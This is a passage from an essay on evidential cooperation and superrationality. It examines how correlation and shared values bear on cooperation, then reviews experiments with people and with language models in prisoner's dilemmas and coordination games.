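A few near-copies of you can change whether you should cooperate. Suppose that in Chi and Aldred's model *C* is 0.001 between you and almost everyone, whatever their values. The ratio is then 1, and you should cooperate. Now replace 22 of the 9,999 agents who share your values with near-copies of you, with whom *C* is 0.9. Your average correlation with the group rises to about 0.003, and defecting becomes slightly better. With 21 near-copies, cooperating would still be better. The same problem could arise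 under the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, on which the world constantly splits into branches. Some branches would contain agents very similar to you, and Chi and Aldred point out that those agents might largely share your values.

Buhler accepts ECL in theory but doubts that humans should change their priorities because of it. He is confident that an agent who resembles Alice because they share an origin is more likely to be correlated with her than one who came to resemble her by a separate route. By analogy, two animals that look and behave exactly the same are probably related, since separate lines of evolution seldom produce the same animal. He thinks separate routes would satisfy his conditions about decision theory, belief formation and evidence even more rarely. But agents with a common origin also tend to have similar values, so the agents who decide as Alice does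 will mostly share her values.

The comparison with animals is weaker if two agents need to be alike in only one respect. Octopuses and vertebrates evolved similar eyes separately, although they have little else in common. If cooperating depends on a short argument that many kinds of mind can discover, agents with very different origins may make the same decision. But Buhler believes it depends on mood and on who explained the argument, in which case the agents would have to be alike in nearly everything.

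Buhler also worries that the correlated agents who do have values different from Alice's may have come to reason like her by a few unusual routes. Their values might then not be typical of agents who accept superrationality, so Alice could study what agents who accept superrationality tend to want and still help the wrong ones.

DiGiovanni, whose model of decision-making also ties correlation to shared values, doubts that ECL should guide action, at least for humans and early AIs, and probably for advanced superintelligences too. How much this tie weakens the case for ECL depends on the gains from cooperating. If few agents share your values and your correlation with them is ten times as strong as with other agents, ECL fails when cooperating produces two or three times as much value, but not when it produces a hundred times as much, as in Oesterheld's example about suffering.

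Oesterheld replies that agents with all kinds of values can follow the same decision theory, and people with very different values do hold the same views about it. If sharing a theory were enough to correlate two agents' decisions, the ratio might be close to 1, but Buhler's example of John and Arif suggests that it isn't enough. Oesterheld's point is a good reason to think that you are correlated with some agents who have other values, but it doesn't show that this correlation is at least a half or a third as strong as your correlation with agents who share your values.

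Treutlein has offered an argument for acting as though your correlations extend beyond exact copies, since far more is at stake if they do. A commenter on Finnveden's essay replies that agents who aren't exact copies may still share your values. The argument could therefore give you a reason to assume you are correlated with more agents, but no reason to help those with other values.

Uncertainty about the ratio is easier to handle than uncertainty about *C* itself. An error that changes your correlation with both groups by the same factor cancels out, so you don't need to know whether your correlation with a distant stranger is one in a thousand or one in a billion. But you need a rough idea of how much faster the correlation falls for agents with other values, and so far people have only guessed.

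### Agents who do the opposite

If many agents did the opposite of what you do, your cooperating would be bad news. Oesterheld's limit on negative correlation, mentioned earlier, is easy to derive. Score each agent 1 for cooperating and 0 for defecting. The variance of one agent's score is at most 1/4. The variance of the total score is the sum of *n* such variances and the covariances of all *n*(*n* − 1) ordered pairs of agents, and a variance can't be negative. The average covariance between two agents therefore can't be lower than

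−1/(4(*n* − 1)).

It can be as high as 1/4 in a group of any size.

If every agent is equally likely to cooperate or defect, *C* is four times the covariance, so an average agent's correlations with all the others can't add up to less than −1. Even in a group of a billion, then, an average agent's cooperation can signal a loss of at most one expected cooperator among the others, as in the earlier example with 20 players.

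The limit applies to averages, so it doesn't hold for every agent. Suppose that 990,000 of a million agents always act alike and the other 10,000 always do the opposite. If you are one of the 10,000 and you cooperate, 990,000 agents defect.

### Evil twins

Agents can also harm your values by deciding exactly as you do. Soto uses "evil twin" for an agent who reasons like you but wants roughly the opposite, and "good twin" for one who reasons like you and wants the same things. He introduced the twins to criticize an argument that William MacAskill and colleagues call the evidentialist's wager. If you are unsure whether EDT or CDT is correct, the wager favours following EDT, because more is at stake under EDT, where your decision is also evidence about many similar agents.

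Soto objected that it is bad for you when your evil twins choose well by their own standards. If you think good and evil twins are equally common, the good news and the bad news cancel, and no more is at stake under EDT than under CDT. Knowing that the numbers of good and evil twins are almost certainly unequal doesn't help unless you also have some idea which is larger.

Investigating whether most of your twins share your values changes whom you are correlated with. Suppose you and 60% of your twins are good, and the rest are evil. If you investigate and learn that agents with your values are the majority, your evil twins investigate and learn that agents with theirs are the minority. Because they now have different evidence from you, your choice tells you much less about theirs.

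Soto later accepted that good twins are probably more common. You know that at least one agent, yourself, reasons like you and has your values, and you have no comparable evidence of an evil twin. If similar reasoning tends to go with similar values, that also makes good twins more common. This link therefore strengthens the case for the wager, even though it weakens the case for ECL.

In Christiano's condition, evil twins are players with a *K* of −1. Suppose 1% of players are good twins, 0.5% are evil twins, and you don't care about the rest. The evil twins cancel half of the good twins' contribution to both mean(*C* × *K*) and mean(*K*), so both sides of the condition shrink by about half. Defecting still becomes better only when you are more than about twice as strongly correlated with your twins as with everyone else, but your choice matters only about half as much. If there were as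 many evil twins as good ones, both sides would be zero, and neither act would be better.

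## What have experiments with people and machines shown?

Experiments have shown that people often expect others to choose as they do, and that many language models cooperate more when told that the other player is similar to them. These findings don't measure how strongly the choices of similar agents are actually correlated, and few experiments have. The clearest figures come from copies of language models, which give the same answer much more often than two people do, but far from always.

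### Choosing without knowing the other's choice

In Hofstadter's 1983 game, twenty of his friends and colleagues each chose a single move, to cooperate or defect, and played it against each of the other 19. Two cooperators earned $3 each, two defectors earned $1 each, and a defector who met a cooperator earned $5 while the cooperator earned nothing. Fourteen players defected and six cooperated, so each defector earned $43 in total and each cooperator $15. If all twenty had cooperated, each would have earned $57.

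Hofstadter had argued that rational players would all reach the same answer, but his friends didn't. Of the 190 possible pairs of players, 106 (56%) chose alike, little better than coin tosses would give. If the game has a right answer, either 30% or 70% of the players missed it. For both error rates, the earlier formula for fallible reasoners, *C* = (1 − 2*ε*)², gives 0.16, far below the 3/7 that EDT requires with these payoffs. This is a rough figure from a single group, and Hofstadter could reply that his argument was about ideal reasoners.

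In *Thinking through Uncertainty* (1992), Eldar Shafir and Amos Tversky had students play one-shot prisoner's dilemmas against a series of opponents, and sometimes told them the opponent's move before they chose. The students cooperated 3% of the time when they knew the opponent had defected, 16% when they knew the opponent had cooperated, and 37% when they didn't know.

A player who would defect whichever move she learned her opponent had made has no causal reason to cooperate when she doesn't know the move. She may have an evidential reason, because her choice is evidence about the opponent's move only until she learns it. Kindness explains the pattern less well, because a kind player should cooperate with a known cooperator, and few students did. But the students may not have thought through the two possibilities. Shafir and Tversky described their behaviour as "quasi-magical thinking",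 in which people act as if they could influence the opponent even though they don't believe they can. The experiment measured cooperation, so it doesn't show whether the students' choices were correlated with their opponents'.

### People treat their own choice as a sample

In psychology, "social projection" is people's tendency to treat their own choice as a sign of what similar people will do. *Evidential equilibria* (Dhami and al-Nowaihi, 2013) adds this to game theory by giving each player a social projection function, which specifies what she believes the others will do for each strategy she might choose. She is reasoning causally if that belief is the same whatever she chooses, and evidentially if it changes with her choice. She may project only onto like-minded players (her ingroup).

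Dhami and al-Nowaihi define an evidential equilibrium as one in which every player does as well as she can according to her own projection function, even if her beliefs turn out to be false. If all the players reason causally and their beliefs are true, this is an ordinary Nash equilibrium, in which nobody could gain by changing only her own strategy. They regard evidential reasoning as a useful rule of thumb that falls short of full rationality. The projection function can take almost any shape, so researchers need data to determine how strongly people project.

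Dhami and al-Nowaihi cite data from a 1977 experiment by Ross and colleagues, who asked students to walk around campus wearing a sandwich board that said "REPENT". Those who agreed estimated that 63.5% of their fellow students would agree too, while those who refused estimated 23.3%. Dhami and al-Nowaihi point out that these estimates can't both be right. Both could still be reasonable, because the two groups had different evidence. The earlier model of a population with an unknown rate of cooperation would justify a gap of 33 percentage points, but the gap among the students was 40. The students probably knew more about their peers than the agents in that model do, so they probably projected their own choices onto others somewhat too much.

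People project their own choices onto others less when they have better information, but they don't stop. In surveys before the US presidential election of 1980, 87% of Carter's voters expected Carter to win, and 80% of Reagan's voters expected Reagan to win. In the much more one-sided election of 1984, almost all of Reagan's voters and most of Mondale's expected Reagan to win, but 29% of Mondale's voters still expected Mondale to win, compared with 0.1% of Reagan's. Wishful thinking could produce the same pattern.

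Dhami and al-Nowaihi cite research in which cooperators in the prisoner's dilemma put the probability that the other player cooperates at between 0.6 and 0.7, and defectors put the probability that the other player defects in the same range. If a single person's beliefs shifted that much with her choice, her *C* would be between 0.2 and 0.4. Suppose mutual cooperation pays 2, mutual defection pays 1, and a lone defector gets 3 while the cooperator gets nothing. EDT then recommends cooperating only if *C* is above 0.5, so a shift of this size would be too small.

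Dhami and al-Nowaihi argue that a dislike of unequal outcomes can't fully explain cooperation either. With the same payoffs, a player would cooperate with a cooperator only if she put a weight of at least 0.67 on not being ahead, and in one set of estimates 90% of people put 0.60 or less on it. They conclude that some people reason evidentially and others causally. Another possibility is that many people cooperate both out of kindness and because they think the other player's choice is correlated with theirs, since the two reasons add up.

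It is also unclear whether cooperators expect others to cooperate because they have decided to cooperate, or decided to cooperate because they already expected others to. An experimenter can separate the two explanations by asking people who aren't playing what they expect the players to do.

### Do observers expect matching choices?

Cason, Sharma and Vadovič (2020), in *Correlated beliefs*, used 11 games in which each of two players has two options. The players met a new opponent in each game and learned no results until the end. Another 101 people, the predictors, ranked the four possible outcomes of each game from most to least likely, and earned more for accurate rankings. About half of the predictors had first played the games themselves, which made little difference.

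In most of the games, at least 60% of predictors gave rankings that were possible only if they believed the players' choices were correlated. For example, a predictor might rank the second player as more likely to cooperate than defect if the first cooperates, but more likely to defect than cooperate if the first defects. A predictor who believed the choices were independent could not give that ranking.

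The actual choices showed no such pattern. The table compares the predictions for the three prisoner's dilemmas with how 36 pairs played. The last column gives the number of matching pairs expected if the players had cooperated as often as they did but chosen independently of each other.

| Prisoner's dilemma | Predictors who expected correlation | Pairs that chose alike | Expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
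| Symmetric | 59 of 101 | 14 of 36 | 18 |
| Larger temptation to defect | 49 of 101 | 17 of 36 | about 19 |
| Unequal payoffs | 45 of 101 | 22 of 36 | about 21 |

If 58% of a group will cooperate and you pair its members at random, one member's choice has practically no statistical relation to her partner's. But the predictors didn't know the rate of cooperation. A predictor who thinks every rate equally likely should give a probability of 1/3 to mutual cooperation, 1/3 to mutual defection and 1/6 to each of the mixed outcomes, which is one of the rankings that Cason and colleagues count as correlated. The results are therefore a good measure of what people believe, but they can't show that the belief is mistaken.

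In a control experiment, the researchers replaced the players with draws from two bingo cages. Only 4–11% of the rankings then implied correlation, so the predictors had understood the task. Cason and colleagues conclude that people associate correlation with human players and not with bingo cages. But the researchers had also told the predictors how likely each cage was to produce each move, so the low percentage could be due to the absence of human players, to knowing these probabilities, or to both.

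### Programs that can see how different they are

*Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium*, which Oesterheld and four co-authors first posted in 2022, studies a prisoner's dilemma in which the players can observe how similar they are. Two people each submit a policy to play for them. Before it moves, each policy receives a number that indicates how different the two policies are, with some random noise added. A simple policy cooperates if the number is at or below a threshold and defects otherwise.

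Suppose cooperating gives the other side 3 and defecting gives one's own side 1. Each side then gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 4 and the other gets nothing. Each policy receives a number equal to the distance between the two thresholds plus noise. The noise is drawn uniformly from 0 to 1, separately for each policy.

If both thresholds are 1, the distance is 0 and the noise never exceeds the threshold, so both policies always cooperate. If you lower your threshold to 0.9, the distance becomes 0.1. Your policy then cooperates only if the noise is at most 0.8, and the other policy only if the noise is at most 0.9. On average, you gain 0.2 from defecting more often but lose 0.3 because the other policy does too.

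| Your threshold, when the other's is 1 | Your policy cooperates | The other policy cooperates | You get, on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 100% | 3 |
| 0.9 | 80% | 90% | 2.9 |
| 0.75 | 50% | 75% | 2.75 |
| 0.5 | 0% | 50% | 2.5 |

Neither person can gain by changing her threshold alone, so full cooperation is a Nash equilibrium. Any shared threshold between 0 and 1 is also an equilibrium, though lower thresholds produce less cooperation, and so is any pair of policies that always defect. The paper also proves that, with a suitable measure of difference, an equilibrium can produce any outcome that gives each player more than the lowest payoff her opponent could force on her.

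When you lower your threshold, you change the number the other policy receives, which causes it to defect more often. Cooperation here therefore doesn't depend on an unobserved correlation, and a follower of CDT would submit the cooperative policy too. In Christiano's terms, this is reciprocity in which the policies respond to similarity.

Oesterheld and his co-authors then tested whether neural networks could learn to cooperate this way. They used a more complicated prisoner's dilemma, in which a network could cooperate to any degree. Full mutual cooperation scored −1 and full mutual defection scored −5. The two networks started from random settings and took turns adjusting to each other. Across 26 runs, they generally ended in mutual defection. Defecting is the best reply to an opponent that doesn't yet reward similarity, so neither network had a reason to start cooperating.

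In another 28 runs, the researchers first trained each network to do well against its own copy and against randomly generated opponents. This taught the networks to cooperate when the difference was small and defect when it was large. After this stage the networks cooperated almost fully with each other, but cooperation soon declined when they trained against each other, and 26 of the 28 runs ended in partial cooperation. The average payoff across all 28 runs was about −2.77, a little over halfway from full defection to full cooperation. These networks were small and built for a single game, but later experimenters have given similar signals to general-purpose language models.

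### Telling language models that they are alike

In *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues told nine models how similar the other player's decision-making was to their own, from 0% to 100%, and collected ten responses at each level. When they didn't mention similarity, every model except GPT-4o, the oldest, defected almost every time.

Six of the nine models behaved much as an EDT agent would. They always defected at 0% similarity, began to cooperate as similarity rose, and always cooperated once it reached a level between 60% and 80%. GPT-5.4 mini defected at every level, even 100%. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated most often at 80% (in 70% of its responses) but never at the highest levels. GPT-4o's choices were mixed throughout.

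In their written reasoning, the models usually discussed maximizing their own points and seldom the total for both players, which suggests that they didn't cooperate mainly out of kindness. Superrational arguments became more common as the similarity figure rose, and appeared in up to 96% of responses. Most models also responded sensibly when the researchers increased the benefit of the other player's cooperation. In the researchers' formal model, this change lowered the similarity at which cooperating becomes worthwhile from 50% to 20% or about 10%. Gemini 3 Flash, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Gemma 4 then almost always cooperated from 10–30% similarity upwards.

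But the models mostly accepted the similarity figure regardless of its basis. The researchers sometimes told them it came from comparing random coin tosses or die rolls, which show nothing about how a player decides. Only DeepSeek and Gemma recognized this, and even they cooperated about 25% and 67% of the time when the figure was 100%. The figure can also be false. If someone told GPT-5.4 mini and Gemini that they were 100% similar, GPT would defect and Gemini would cooperate.

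The way similarity is measured can affect whether models cooperate or defect. When Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues scored five models by how often they gave the same answers on a very difficult exam, the scores were low and the models then mostly defected against each other. Their average payoff was 1.02, where mutual defection gives 1 and mutual cooperation gives 2. When the same models instead read each other's answers and explanations from that exam and judged the similarity themselves, they gave high scores, and the average payoff rose to 1.62.

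Other researchers have told models that they are playing against themselves. In *Towards Predictive Models of Strategic Behaviour in Large Language Model Agents*, Za, Panos and Čuhel analysed more than 200,000 decisions by seven models. They found that cooperation depended on the correlation a model inferred and not on the other player's identity, so a model cooperated as much with a stranger whose choices were correlated with its own as with a correlated copy of itself.

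This may explain why simply telling agents that they are identical has had inconsistent effects. In *The AI in the Mirror* (2025), Long and Teplica had models play a game in which they could contribute to a common fund. Models instructed to pursue the common good generally contributed less when they learned that they were playing against themselves, while those instructed to pursue their own gain contributed more. Llama 4 was an exception, and the differences were at most four points. These models are now out of date. The game was also repeated, so the players could respond to each other's earlier contributions.

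### How often copies of a model agree

In *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture*, Ballestero, Hosseini and colleagues (2026) measured agreement by asking 301 people and 16 language models to name things such as a colour, a city or a positive number. Some only had to give a valid answer, some were rewarded for matching another participant's answer, and some for giving a different one. The researchers asked each model every question 50 times in separate sessions and calculated how often two answers matched.

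| Task | Two people | Two copies of one model | Two different models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Give any valid answer | 14% | 58% | 36% |
| Give the same answer | 31% | 72% | 52% |
| Give different answers | 4% | 27% | 8% |

Replacing a copy with a different model lowered agreement by about 20 percentage points in every task. Different models still matched each other more often than people did, probably because their developers trained them on similar text.

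These rates aren't values of *C*, and they don't measure how often copies would match in a prisoner's dilemma, which has only two options. One copy's answer is evidence about the other's only if you don't already know how often the model gives each answer.

The third task resembles Wei Dai's game, in which numbered copies win only if they choose different letters. The models' written reasoning showed that they understood they needed an unusual answer to avoid matching, but copies often thought of the same one. Two copies of Gemma 3 27B matched 93% of the time. When the researchers had models list up to 100 answers and then pick one at random, matches between copies fell to 12%.

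Telling a model that it faced an identical copy changed how it reasoned but hardly changed the results. Agreement rose by 1.7 percentage points when the goal was to match and fell by 2 points when the goal was to differ. Most of the agreement therefore came from the models' shared habits and general reasoning about the task, not from knowing that the other player was a copy.

Ballestero and colleagues also made the copies less alike. When they gave each copy a persona with the age, occupation and education of one of the human participants, the copies agreed less often. Raising the temperature, the setting that controls how randomly a model chooses its words, had the same effect. Even at the highest temperature, the copies agreed more often than people did. The models date from 2025 or earlier, so newer ones may behave differently.

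How near-copies with different personas behave towards their opponents can also depend on the scale of the payoffs, even though multiplying every payoff by the same number gives a player no new reason to cooperate or defect. In *More at Stake* (2026), five models played a repeated prisoner's dilemma with either a selfish or a cooperative persona. When no payoff was larger than 1, all five cooperated more when given the selfish persona. With larger payoffs, Claude and Gemini cooperated more when given the cooperative one. But in the one-shot game that Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues used, multiplying the payoffs by 3 or 10 made no important difference.

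In *Representational Similarity and Model Behavior in Multi-Agent Interaction*, Potter, Eisape and colleagues (2026) measured how similarly 23 open models represent the same texts internally, then had all 276 possible pairs, including pairs of identical models, play cooperative games. More similar pairs cooperated better. In three of the four games, the players saw each other's choices and reasoning after every round, so they could adapt to each other. The exception was a word game in which one model gives a one-word hint and the other guesses the secret word. Success in that game depends on understanding a partner rather than making the same choice, and the most similar pairs made about 66% more correct guesses than the least similar.

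Models from the same family were usually more alike, but the least similar pair was two sizes of the same model, Gemma 3.
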